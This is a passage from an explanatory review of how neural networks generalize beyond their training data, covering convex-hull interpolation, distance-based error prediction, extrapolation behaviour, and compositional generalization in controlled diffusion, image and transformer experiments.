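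The small number of dimensions also explains most of the result. With only eight numbers per image and tens of thousands of training images, we would expect most new images to be inside the hull for almost any choice of those numbers. With 16 numbers, about half are inside, which is between the shares that Balestriero and colleagues report for 10 and 20 features. The two studies therefore agree about the geometry but differ over which space to examine.

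Their remaining objection is that compression itself can place a point among others that it was originally outside of. Plotting methods did this to the corners of a cube, making them look surrounded. That test did not include autoencoders, but they can have the same effect.

Bonnasse-Gahot has a good answer to part of this, since the reconstructed activities gave the same accuracy and so preserved what the network uses to classify. But that does not require preserving everything about an image. Both datasets have ten classes, and a few numbers can record which of ten groups an image belongs to, so the low dimension that the autoencoder found may partly reflect the small number of possible answers. Because the small space can leave out other information, it could also hide novelty. If we gave a handwritten digit to a network trained on CIFAR-10 photos, the autoencoder would turn it into eight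 numbers like any other image, and those numbers might well be inside the hull. The experiments used only ordinary test images from the same collections, so they did not test this.

Whether networks interpolate depends on the space in which the hull is drawn. Both papers reject hull membership as a guide to a network's performance. Bonnasse-Gahot found distance to be informative, but Balestriero and colleagues did not test it.

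### Distance to the training data in larger models

The best recent evidence on distance from the training data comes from models that predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, attaches to a protein. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested the best-known of these, AlphaFold 3, and three similar models on 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended. For each structure, the paper identified the most similar training example, counting two structures as similar only if they had similar ligands in similar positions in similar protein pockets. The models' success rate rose clearly with this similarity.

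A control experiment suggests that the unfamiliar cases were not simply harder. A conventional program that places ligands by physical rules, when given the true shape of the protein, did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data. When the closest training example was very similar, copying its ligand's position did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on one of the two accuracy measures.

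More data did not obviously help with unfamiliar cases. Boltz-2, a newer model, was trained on over 25,000 additional database entries, so more of the test cases resembled something in its training data. But at a given level of similarity, it did no better than its predecessor. The models did somewhat better on ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, and these ligands accounted for most of the successes at low similarity.

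Earlier evaluations treated a protein as new if its sequence was less than 40% identical to any in training, and used a similar cut-off for the chemical make-up of ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues show that many complexes that these tests count as new have nearly the same arrangement of protein and ligand as one in the training data. The models usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape reasonably well, even when similarity to the training data was low. They were more likely to fail when a ligand sat in a new position in an otherwise familiar pocket.

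In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) compared this similarity score with other warning signs in seven such models. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Warning sign | AUC |
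|---|---|
| Agreement among 25 repeated predictions | 0.866 |
| Similarity to the closest training example | 0.771 |
| The model's confidence in how ligand and protein fit together | 0.757 |
| The model's overall confidence | 0.714 |

Similarity to the training data therefore helps predict whether the model is correct, but agreement among the model's own predictions is a better guide. When similarity was low and agreement high, 82% of the top predictions were correct, compared with 31% when similarity was high and agreement low. The similarity score also depends on the ligand's true position, so it can't be calculated in advance. Broster and colleagues suggest that similarity is the weaker guide because researchers have to choose which kinds of resemblance to measure, and the model may have learned patterns they don't know about.

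Low similarity to the training data also doesn't always mean failure. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that co-folding models can accurately reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in their training data. Three of the models placed 92% to 94% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 83% for a conventional program. All the ligands were bound to the same enzyme, however, so this isn't evidence about new proteins.

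For language models the evidence is weaker. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often the word sequences in a question occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On open-ended factual questions, the counts predicted correct answers with an AUC of only about 0.6, and they were useless for questions about a supplied passage. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better. Combining the two measures helped most on one of three question sets, where it correctly judged whether an answer was right 73% of the time, against 64% for the probabilities alone. Results on that set varied a lot between runs, however, and the gain on the other two was at most about two points.

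Word overlap is a crude measure of distance, since the same question can be worded in different ways. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) instead used a model that scores similarity of meaning. It tested two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had been trained further on made-up examples of how to use an unfamiliar code library. Removing the training examples most similar to the test problems hurt performance no more than removing the same number at random. This suggests that success didn't depend on a few very close examples. But the filter removed mainly the top 5% by each measure, so the remaining examples may have been nearly as close.

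For image recognition, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) measured a different kind of distance, the one between an object and its background. It placed objects on backgrounds that were more or less related to them in meaning, and all 35 models did worse as the mismatch grew, losing 9 to 19 percentage points from the best matches to the worst. Mismatched pairs are only presumed to be rare in training photos.

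These results support a moderate version of the claim that networks fail far from their training data. Distance from that data often predicts errors, and it did so better than hull membership in the one direct comparison described here. But the prediction is only partial, and its accuracy depends on whether the distance measure reflects what the model relies on.

### Outside the hull and in distribution

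Suppose someone shuffles 60,000 photos, trains a network on 50,000 and keeps the other 10,000 for testing. Practically all the test photos will be outside the convex hull of the training photos. They are also in distribution, because the shuffle alone decided which photos went where. A different shuffle could have put a given test photo in the training set, and it would still have been outside the hull of the other training photos.

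An input outside the hull can be in distribution, and the reverse also happens. A blend of several training photos is inside the hull by construction, but it is out of distribution because no camera would produce it.

Balestriero and colleagues claim that networks always extrapolate, and cite the networks' strong results as a reason not to avoid extrapolation. Those results come from tests on fresh data from the same source as the training data, so they are not evidence of how a network will behave when the source changes.

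By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did test models on data from a changed source. The models were networks trained in advance on large numbers of tables, and the test data covered credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. On all three datasets, every model did worse on data from the changed source than on fresh data from the original one. Models trained on real tables scored somewhat higher than those trained on artificial ones, but their scores dropped at least as much when the source changed.

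## How do networks handle unseen values, values out of range and unseen combinations?

Models for tabular data did worse when the source of the data changed, but real sources change in many ways at once, so such tests do not show which kind of change caused the drop. Researchers can separate three kinds of change by generating images with a program. If the training images contain circles of 3 cm and 4 cm, a 3.5 cm circle falls in a gap between trained values, and a 20 cm circle falls outside their range. The third kind is an unseen combination, such as the red circle. All three can be outside the support, but networks handle them very differently.

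### Predictions beyond the training range

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces joined together. If we keep moving through the input space in one direction, the function therefore eventually becomes linear, but we cannot infer from this how far we have to go.

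Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, gave a more precise answer for very wide two-layer networks. Let $v$ be any direction from the origin, and let $f(tv)$ be the prediction at distance $t$ along it. Then, for any step $h > 0$,

$$\frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope for that direction. The difference from that slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly linear close to the edge of the training data.

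Suppose a network has learned $y = x^2$ from examples with $x$ between -1 and 1. If it continues past $x = 1$ at the curve's slope there, which is 2, it predicts $2x - 1$. At $x = 3$ it predicts 5 instead of 9, and at $x = 10$ it predicts 19 instead of 100. The error is $x^2 - (2x - 1) = (x-1)^2$.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, ran a similar experiment with training values between -3 and 3. One network used GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Far outside the training range, its slopes were about 5.5 on one side and -5.9 on the other, close to the true edge slopes of 6 and -6. At $x = 200$, where the correct answer is 40,000, it output about 1,100. A network of sigmoid units, which have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

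Networks can extrapolate correctly when the true function also continues in a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved this for linear functions, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network can learn $|x|$ and continue it with almost no error if the training range includes the corner at zero. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight pieces, but a network that has seen only three teeth will not continue the pattern.

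Extrapolation is difficult partly because functions that nearly agree on the training range can differ greatly outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares $x^2$ with $4^{x-1}$. The two functions are equal at 1 and 2 and differ by less than 0.27 in between, but at $x = 10$ the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. It is hard to tell from noisy data between 1 and 2 which function produced them. A network trained on noisy samples of $x^2$ from that interval had an average error of 85% between 2 and 10, compared with about 90% for always answering 4.

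Changing how the input is encoded can help a network extrapolate. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on $\sin(x)$ over a single cycle and tested them on the next one. The error was 156% for the network that received $x$ and 0.3% for the one that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, because those values repeat every cycle and so the test inputs resembled the training inputs. This only works if someone knows in advance that the function is periodic.

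### A straight line or a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs instead moved toward a constant as the test data shifted further from the training data. That constant was roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. The researchers trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on shifted data, such as photos with added noise or sketches of objects that had appeared only as photos in training. They measured the shift by how well a simple classifier could tell the test data from the training data.

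If a network is trained on $y = x^2$ with examples spread evenly between -1 and 1, the constant guess with the lowest squared error is the average, 1/3. At $x = 3$, a network that reverted to that constant would predict 1/3, while one that continued in a straight line from $x = 1$, keeping its slope there, would predict 5.

Both findings can hold because they concern different departures from the training data. Xu and colleagues consider inputs that move further out along a line, so their values grow without limit. Rotating a digit or turning a photo into a sketch changes the pattern but keeps the pixel values in their usual range. Kang and colleagues found that such inputs match the network's weights less well than training inputs do. The signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the output then depends mainly on the network's bias terms, which don't depend on the input. The findings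 are also formally compatible, since a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero.

A network's design also affects which pattern appears. Layer normalization is an operation that rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such operation keeps the average output of a very wide network within fixed limits, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's small tests on a wave, a line and a parabola, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while normalized ones soon levelled off. Continuing the trend is the better rule for the straight line, so a bounded output can still be wrong.

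Rocha and colleagues cite normalization, bounded outputs and high-dimensional inputs to explain why the outputs of the networks in the 2023 study drifted to a constant. Normalization cannot be the whole reason, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks without it.

The drift to a constant also has exceptions. Images deliberately altered to cause errors moved a network's predictions away from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces gave higher ages when the images contained scattered noisy pixels, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

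When a network falls back on a constant prediction for unfamiliar inputs, whether that prediction is safe depends on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues gave a system a reward of 1 for a correct label, -4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is -3.5, so a network that predicts rewards and falls back on these averages will decline. An ordinary classifier hasn't learned to decline, so it still names a class.

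### Gaps and ranges in a controlled experiment

Photo collections do not come with a list of the values they contain, so it is hard to tell whether an unseen value lies inside or outside the training range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* by using a program to draw all the training images. They trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, to draw simple shapes with specified values, such as a radius of 12 pixels. Software then measured the resulting images.

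The standard model had 22 million parameters and learned each property from 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Depending on the property, a drawing counted as correct if its radius was within about 5%, its position within 2 pixels, its angle within 5 degrees or its number of objects exactly right. The researchers trained ten copies for rotation and three for each other property. The copies differed only in their random starting point. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies after the ± sign.

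| Property | Trained values | Values tested out of range | Accuracy on trained values | Accuracy in gaps | Accuracy out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (radius) | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 100% | 96.8% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 7.5 |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels beyond that square | 100% | 97.4% ± 3.2 | 29.7% ± 16.8 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining 89 whole degrees | 100% | 100% ± 0 | 68.0% ± 28.9 |
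| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 objects | 100% | no test | 52.5% ± 34.5 |

The results for gaps are weak evidence of interpolation because the trained values were so close together that always drawing the nearest one would score 100% for position and rotation, and about 70% for size. Better evidence comes from extra rotation models whose training angles were 30 degrees apart. In the middle of each gap, drawing the nearest trained angle would give an error of 15 degrees. The models' average error there was 2.6, 3.1 and 10.6 degrees in three single runs with different ranges, so they did fill the gaps, though not always well.

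The size models did well a short distance outside their training range and then failed. Every copy usually succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and down to 3, but failed from 27 up and at 1. When the researchers trained single models on other ranges, the limits moved with the range, so they do not reflect a fixed difficulty with large or small circles. The position models dropped from 49% at 4.6 pixels beyond the trained square to 11% at 5.8, and they tended to pull distant circles inward.

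The average score on out-of-range values therefore depends on how far outside the range those values lie, so the averages for the four properties are not directly comparable. On values that lie outside the range by at most a sixth of its width, the size models score 100%, the rotation models 68% and the position models 30%. No count test uses values that close to the range.

Of the ten rotation models, four drew every angle with an average error below 2 degrees. Three had average errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three failed badly near 0 degrees, the angle farthest from training, with average errors of 43 to 59 degrees. Within the trained range, all ten performed almost identically, with errors of about 0.3 degrees on trained angles and 0.5 degrees in the gaps between them. In-distribution tests therefore did not show which models would fail.

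These models received each angle as its sine and cosine, a point on a circle, so every unseen angle is outside the convex hull of the trained ones. Angles halfway between trained ones are only just outside the hull, while 0 degrees is outside it by about 29% of the circle's radius. All ten models drew the halfway angles correctly, but only four were reliable at 0 degrees.

### Changes of design and more data

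Changing how a model received its request often made extrapolation worse. With two standard encodings that turn a number into a set of waves, accuracy on out-of-range sizes fell from 51.5% to below 10%. When the models instead received a sentence stating the value, encoded by a pre-trained text model, accuracy in the size gaps fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, far below the score for always drawing the nearest trained size. This result comes from a single run, but it fits the earlier point that what counts as a gap depends on the encoding.

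No design was best for every property. A U-Net, a type of convolutional network, reached 80% on out-of-range counts but only 11% on out-of-range angles. Enlarging the standard model to about 306 million parameters raised average accuracy for position and count but not for size or rotation. Accuracy for position and count varied widely between copies of the enlarged model.

Training on eight times as many images from the same range made no clear difference to any of the four properties. The models in that test had not learned to draw even the trained counts reliably, so we can conclude little about counting from this result.

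The count results also varied widely. One of the three models failed on every out-of-range count except 0, while the others usually managed 1, 8 and 9. In a related experiment, the form of the request made a large difference. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on images of one to three objects and specified where the objects should go. Models given the locations marked on a grid could draw up to seven objects, but those given the same locations as a list could not draw more than three.

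In the successful model, each part of the image depended mainly on nearby location requests, so drawing another object mostly meant repeating a familiar local task. Bradley tested this explanation on a model that had been trained with the location of only one object per image and could draw at most two. Redesigning the model so that each part of the image depended only on nearby requests raised the limit to nine. Sethi and colleagues' models had a different task, since they received only the number of objects and had to determine the locations as well.

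### Unseen combinations

Sethi and colleagues sort their tests for pairs of properties into four categories:

| Category | What the request contains | Example after training on radii of 6 to 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| A | a combination from training | a radius and shape that appeared together |
| B | familiar values that never appeared together | a square of 8 pixels, if only other shapes had that size |
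| C | one value out of range | a circle of 18 pixels |
| D | both values out of range | a radius of 18 pixels at a position outside the trained area |

For category B, the main variable is coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in the training data. The next table shows accuracy for each property on unseen combinations, averaged over six models.

| Pair | At 25% coverage | At 75% coverage |
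|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | colour 95%, shape 93% | both 100% |
| Colour and position | colour 97%, position 100% | both 100% |
| Position and shape | position 98%, shape 13% | both 100% |
| Position and rotation | position 65%, rotation 6% | both 100% |
| Position and size | position 100%, size 46% | both about 100% |
| Colour and count | colour 80%, count 38% | colour 100%, count 97% |
| Size and shape | size 26%, shape 34% | size 72%, shape 94% |
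| Shape and count | shape 13%, count 70% | shape 10%, count 46% |

Every combination came with the same number of images, so models with higher coverage also saw more images and trained for longer, and this comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. A separate experiment with four shapes and eight colours held the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and varied how many of the 32 combinations they contained. Accuracy rose with coverage even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 24 combinations, the models drew every unseen combination correctly.

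The researchers then trained models on four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours, with about 15,000 images each time, and counted how many colours each shape appeared with on average. With two colours per shape, accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40%. With four, it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was 100% in every setting.

Six colours per shape is not a general threshold, and under the right conditions two combinations per value can provably suffice. The experiment had only twelve settings, and the total number of combinations predicted accuracy about as well as the number of colours per shape. Results at two colours per shape also varied widely between copies of the network. One reason missing combinations can be a problem comes from the theory of Xu and colleagues, whose guarantee for linear functions requires training data in every direction. Data in which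 camels appear only in deserts leave some directions out.

Shape and count was the only pair for which neither property improved. In 79% of the drawings at 75% coverage, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. The program drew these objects 10 pixels wide with centres 12.5 pixels apart, so a slight error could close the gap. The models left the gap in the combinations they had trained on, so the failure is real, but the layout probably made it look worse than a simple confusion of shapes would. The pair is also a weak test of coverage. It has only 12 combinations, and every value had to appear at least once, so the training sets labeled 25% and 50% actually contained 50% and 58% of the combinations.

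Accuracy on size and shape improved but stayed below 100%. Most of the remaining errors were shapes of the wrong size, and two thirds of the size errors were triangles with a radius of 12 pixels drawn about 8% too large.

### One value out of range can spoil another

A request can combine an impossible or unfamiliar value with ordinary ones. If a network handled each property separately, a position outside the trained range would cause errors only in position. Sethi and colleagues tested this with a model that had learned size, position, shape and colour together, at 75% coverage.

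| Request | Size correct | Position correct | Shape correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values in range, unseen combination | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

An out-of-range size reduced accuracy only on size. An out-of-range position also reduced accuracy on shape, to 32%, although the requested shapes were all familiar. In most of these drawings the object was too malformed to match any shape. This result comes from a single model trained on four properties, but two models trained on three properties showed the same pattern, with shape accuracy of 20% and 60%. In models trained on two properties, an out-of-range position lowered accuracy on familiar sizes from nearly 100% to 9%, and on familiar angles from 100% to 54%.

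An earlier benchmark had more favourable results. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models on the reverse task, inferring properties from an image. When only one property was out of range, the models tended to predict a value for it from the range they had seen, but remained fairly accurate about the others. Properties may be easier to separate when inferring them from an image than when drawing them, since a drawing has to get every requested property right at once. But the studies also used different images and networks, so this explanation is uncertain.

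### Synthetic images and small models

Sethi and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards on images of a few plain shapes. Textured backgrounds lowered accuracy on out-of-range sizes by about 20 points and raised it for rotation by a similar amount, though the rotation change was within the variation between copies of the model. With images of 128 by 128 pixels, accuracy on out-of-range sizes was about the same as before, and the rotation models again split into good and bad ones. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one kind of drawing, but they do not show what happens with photos.

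The researchers also asked eight pre-trained text-to-image models to draw red circles and arrows with a stated size, position, angle or number. None did better than chance on size. The best model, FLUX.2 klein, got 89% of positions, 74% of angles and 58% of counts right. These models were trained on large collections of captioned images whose contents are unknown, so a wrong count might result from a value or combination missing from the training data, or from a failure to interpret the prompt correctly.

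Evidence from video models has the same limitation. *The Flip Test* (2026) tested them on pairs of almost identical opening frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. On simulated scenes, no model got both videos right for more than 5.3% of the pairs, although guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The models often showed the same outcome for both frames, and larger or newer ones were hardly better. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) reports more controlled experiments in which scaling up video models led to perfect results in distribution but did not prevent failures on out-of-distribution tests and new combinations.

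## What must training contain for new combinations to work?

The best-known test of unseen combinations is SCAN, a set of written commands that a network must turn into sequences of actions. Lake and Baroni introduced it in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). In one version, training includes commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but the verb "jump" appears only alone, and the network must then carry out "jump twice". People find this easy because, as *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out, anyone who learns that "dax" is a verb can use it in all kinds of sentences without knowing what it means. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the recurrent networks of the time, which process a sentence word by word, were almost perfect on a random selection of new commands but nearly always failed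 on the new verb and did badly on longer commands. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested new arrangements of words that had all appeared in longer commands, and found more generalization but no mastery of the rules. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported human-like generalization from a network that used meta-learning, practising on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones.

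*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained only on SCAN solve the ordinary test but not longer commands or new sentence templates, while the paper's own specialised system gets 99.59% of the full task right. Several other systems come close to a perfect score, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they need either extra training data or designs that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests.

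It is harder to tell how well large language models handle new combinations. They routinely write new programs out of familiar functions, so they can clearly recombine known elements. *CompoST* (2025), a benchmark of questions over structured data, says in its review of earlier work that even large transformers consistently struggle with unseen combinations. However, the studies it cites for this tested networks far smaller than today's, such as the 2018 language model BERT. A high score on SCAN would also be weak evidence, because SCAN has been on the web since 2017 and a model's training data may contain the answers.

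### Sequences of functions

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on transformers, from an experiment that controlled the training data. Small transformers were trained to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters. One set of functions manipulates text, for example by sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or returning the most frequent letter. The other set is six random substitution tables that each replace every letter with another. "Direct" models learned only from the final answers, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the result after each function.

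In one test, the training set contained 80% of all possible sequences of a given length. Direct models got every answer wrong on the remaining sequences of substitution tables, at every length from two to six. They did much better on the text functions, because different sequences of those functions often have the same effect. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, taking that letter and then sorting gives the same result whether the non-vowels are removed before or after those two steps. A new sequence may therefore compute a function that the model has already learned.

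To measure this effect, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences whose outputs agreed on at least 1% of strings. Direct models scored 4% when no test sequence shared a group with a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence did. Fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3-1B, a pre-trained language model, showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned the larger Llama 3-8B to predict the output of programs. It improved a lot on new implementations of functions from the fine-tuning set but very little on most other functions. Real programs vary in many ways at once, so shared functions may not explain all the difference.

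Step-by-step models solved almost all unseen sequences of the length they had trained on. Their accuracy fell when functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training, and it fell sharply for sequences much shorter or longer than those in training. Language models that reason in writing before answering are probably more like these models than like the direct ones.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as new only if it does something that no training combination does. By that standard, many published tests overstate how well networks generalize.

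### A grid of combinations

Combinations are easier to count with images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) chose two factors, such as digit and colour, and gave each $n$ values, making a grid of $n^2$ combinations. Training included $k$ combinations for each value, and the test used the other $n(n-k)$. A 50-layer ResNet learned to name both values in each image.

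With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, training covers six of the nine combinations. The network was nearly perfect on those six, but on the other three its accuracy at naming the digit dropped by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is worse than the 33% it would get by guessing. A likely reason is that if 7s are never red in training, for example, the network learns to treat red as evidence against a 7. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one of the two factors dropped much less, by 3% to 17%.

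After the researchers quadrupled the number of images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower. This test used $k = 1$, where every digit has a single colour of its own. The labels then fit the digit and the colour equally well, however many images there are, so the test is weak evidence about less extreme cases. A similar test with $k = 2$ on photographs of real objects is better evidence, and it also found no benefit from more images. Sethi and colleagues likewise found that diffusion models gain from more combinations but not consistently from more images of each.

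More combinations did help. The next table compares the ResNet with a vision transformer, each trained on 60,000 images.

| Dataset | Combinations seen per value | ResNet-50, unseen combinations | Vision transformer, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 66% | 71% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 95% | 95% |
| Irregular shapes | 13 of 14 | 80% | 66% |

High coverage was not always enough. On the irregular shapes, doubling the number of images lowered the transformer's score to 57%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best version of each network by its score on the test itself. With $k$ fixed, adding more values (raising $n$) also improved accuracy, even though the share of combinations in the training set fell.

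Uselis and colleagues then examined the networks' features, which they call linearly factored, or additive, if the features of a red 7 are the sum of one set of numbers for red and another for 7. With less than about 10% of the combinations in training, the features did not reliably identify single values, such as red. Between 25% and 75%, they contained enough information to identify each value, but accuracy on unseen combinations was 60% to 80%. Above about 75%, the features were close to additive, and accuracy exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

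### Why additive features need few combinations

If the features are additive, a few combinations determine all the others. For example, with three shapes and three colours, training on two combinations for each shape and each colour determines the remaining three.

| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | seen | seen | new |
| Shape 2 | new | seen | seen |
| Shape 3 | seen | new | seen |

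Let $f(i,j)$ be the features of shape $i$ in colour $j$. Additivity means that $f(i,j) = a_i + b_j$, where $a_i$ depends only on the shape and $b_j$ only on the colour. Then the seen combinations give the features of each new one:

$$f(1,3) = f(1,2) - f(2,2) + f(2,3)$$
$$f(2,1) = f(2,3) - f(3,3) + f(3,1)$$
$$f(3,2) = f(3,1) - f(1,1) + f(1,2)$$

The right-hand side of the first line expands to $(a_1 + b_2) - (a_2 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_3)$. Everything cancels except $a_1 + b_3$, which is $f(1,3)$. The other lines work the same way.

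A network's final layer classifies shape by computing a score for each shape, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Suppose the score for shape 1 is exactly 1 on every seen picture of shape 1 and exactly 0 on every other seen picture. The first equation then gives a score of $1 - 0 + 0 = 1$ on the new combination of shape 1 and colour 3. The other two give $0 - 0 + 0 = 0$ for shape 2 in colour 1 and $0 - 1 + 1 = 0$ for shape 3 in colour 2. The equations still hold with the constant included, because each adds two combinations and subtracts one, which leaves the constant counted once. The same argument covers the other shapes and the colours, so a classifier that fits the six seen combinations exactly is right on all nine.

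Such scores exist only under the assumption of linear independence, which holds if none of the four steps $a_2 - a_1$, $a_3 - a_1$, $b_2 - b_1$ and $b_3 - b_1$ is a weighted sum of the others. If, for example, $a_2 - a_1$ equalled $b_2 - b_1$, shape 2 in colour 1 would have the same features as shape 1 in colour 2, and no classifier could tell them apart. With $n$ values per factor there are $2(n-1)$ steps, so the features need at least that many dimensions. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when there are many values.

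The fit also has to be exact, but ordinary training only pushes each score to the right side of a boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0.5, and the scores for "shape 1" on the three seen combinations in the first equation are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. All three are on the correct side, but the score for the new combination is $0.6 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3$, which is on the wrong side.

The paper's proof instead solves for the shape and colour vectors separately and describes the equations as having full rank, which would mean a single solution. But there are many solutions, because we can add the same vector to every $a_i$ and subtract it from every $b_j$ without changing any picture's features. The result still holds because it depends only on the sums.

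Suppose we draw a line between a shape and a colour for every combination in training. If features are additive, training determines the features of a new combination exactly when a chain of these lines connects its shape to its colour. On the three-by-three grid, five combinations are enough if their lines connect all the shapes and colours. On a four-by-four grid, eight can be too few, even if every value appears in two combinations. For example, if shapes 1 and 2 appear only in colours 1 and 2, and shapes 3 and 4 only in colours 3 and 4, no line connects the two halves, so the features of shape 1 in colour 3 could be anything. By this standard, the training data for SCAN's "jump" test contain enough information, because "jump" and "walk" both appear alone, and "walk" also appears in "walk twice".

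The proof assumes additive features and does not explain how a network comes to have them. Uselis and colleagues' networks developed them only after training on most of the grid, far more than two combinations per value. Pre-training provides part of the structure. The researchers tested DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. With two combinations per value and additive features assumed, the best model identified at least one factor with over 90% accuracy in every dataset, but no model was perfect on all the datasets.

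Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a partial converse for factors with two values each. If a classifier gets every combination right after training on any one of a family of suitable sets, and gives the same probabilities whichever set it trained on, then its features must be additive and the steps for different factors must be at right angles. They call the equal-probability requirement an idealization. The features of CLIP and similar models have this structure only in part, and models that come closer to it do better on unseen combinations.

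### When scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) conclude in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that larger datasets and larger networks are enough, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. They generated tasks from a set of $M$ modules, each a table of weights. Each task is a small network whose weights are a weighted sum of up to $K$ modules. The network under test receives an input and a description of the task, and has to give the same output as the small network. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with $K$.

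Plain networks learned to do tasks they had never trained on, once they were large enough and had trained on enough different tasks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger families required training on a smaller share. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can solve all the tasks with a number of neurons proportional to $M$, whereas memorizing them would take exponentially many. They leave open whether training is guaranteed to find the smaller solution.

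Success required every module to occur in the training tasks and the modules to be connected, meaning that no group of modules occurred only with each other. The researchers prove that without this connection, several different task families fit the same training data, just as the two halves of the four-by-four grid leave the other combinations undetermined. Performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common.

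Uselis and colleagues use "more data" to mean more images of the same combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues use it to mean new combinations. Both groups found that new combinations help, and that networks succeed when the parts of the input can be identified from simple weighted sums of the networks' features. In Redhardt and colleagues' networks, the more accurately such sums identified a task's modules, the better the network did on unseen tasks. The relationship was weaker but still clear in four image generators.

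The two studies differ on how much coverage is necessary. Uselis and colleagues needed about 75% of the grid, while Redhardt and colleagues succeeded with a small fraction of the possible tasks. Comparing these shares is misleading, because 75% of a ten-by-ten grid is 75 combinations, while 1% of a million tasks is 10,000. Redhardt and colleagues also gave their networks a complete description of each task, whereas an image network has to learn from the pixels that digit and colour are separate things. This probably explains only part of the difference, because Redhardt and colleagues' larger networks also did well when the description scrambled the list of modules.

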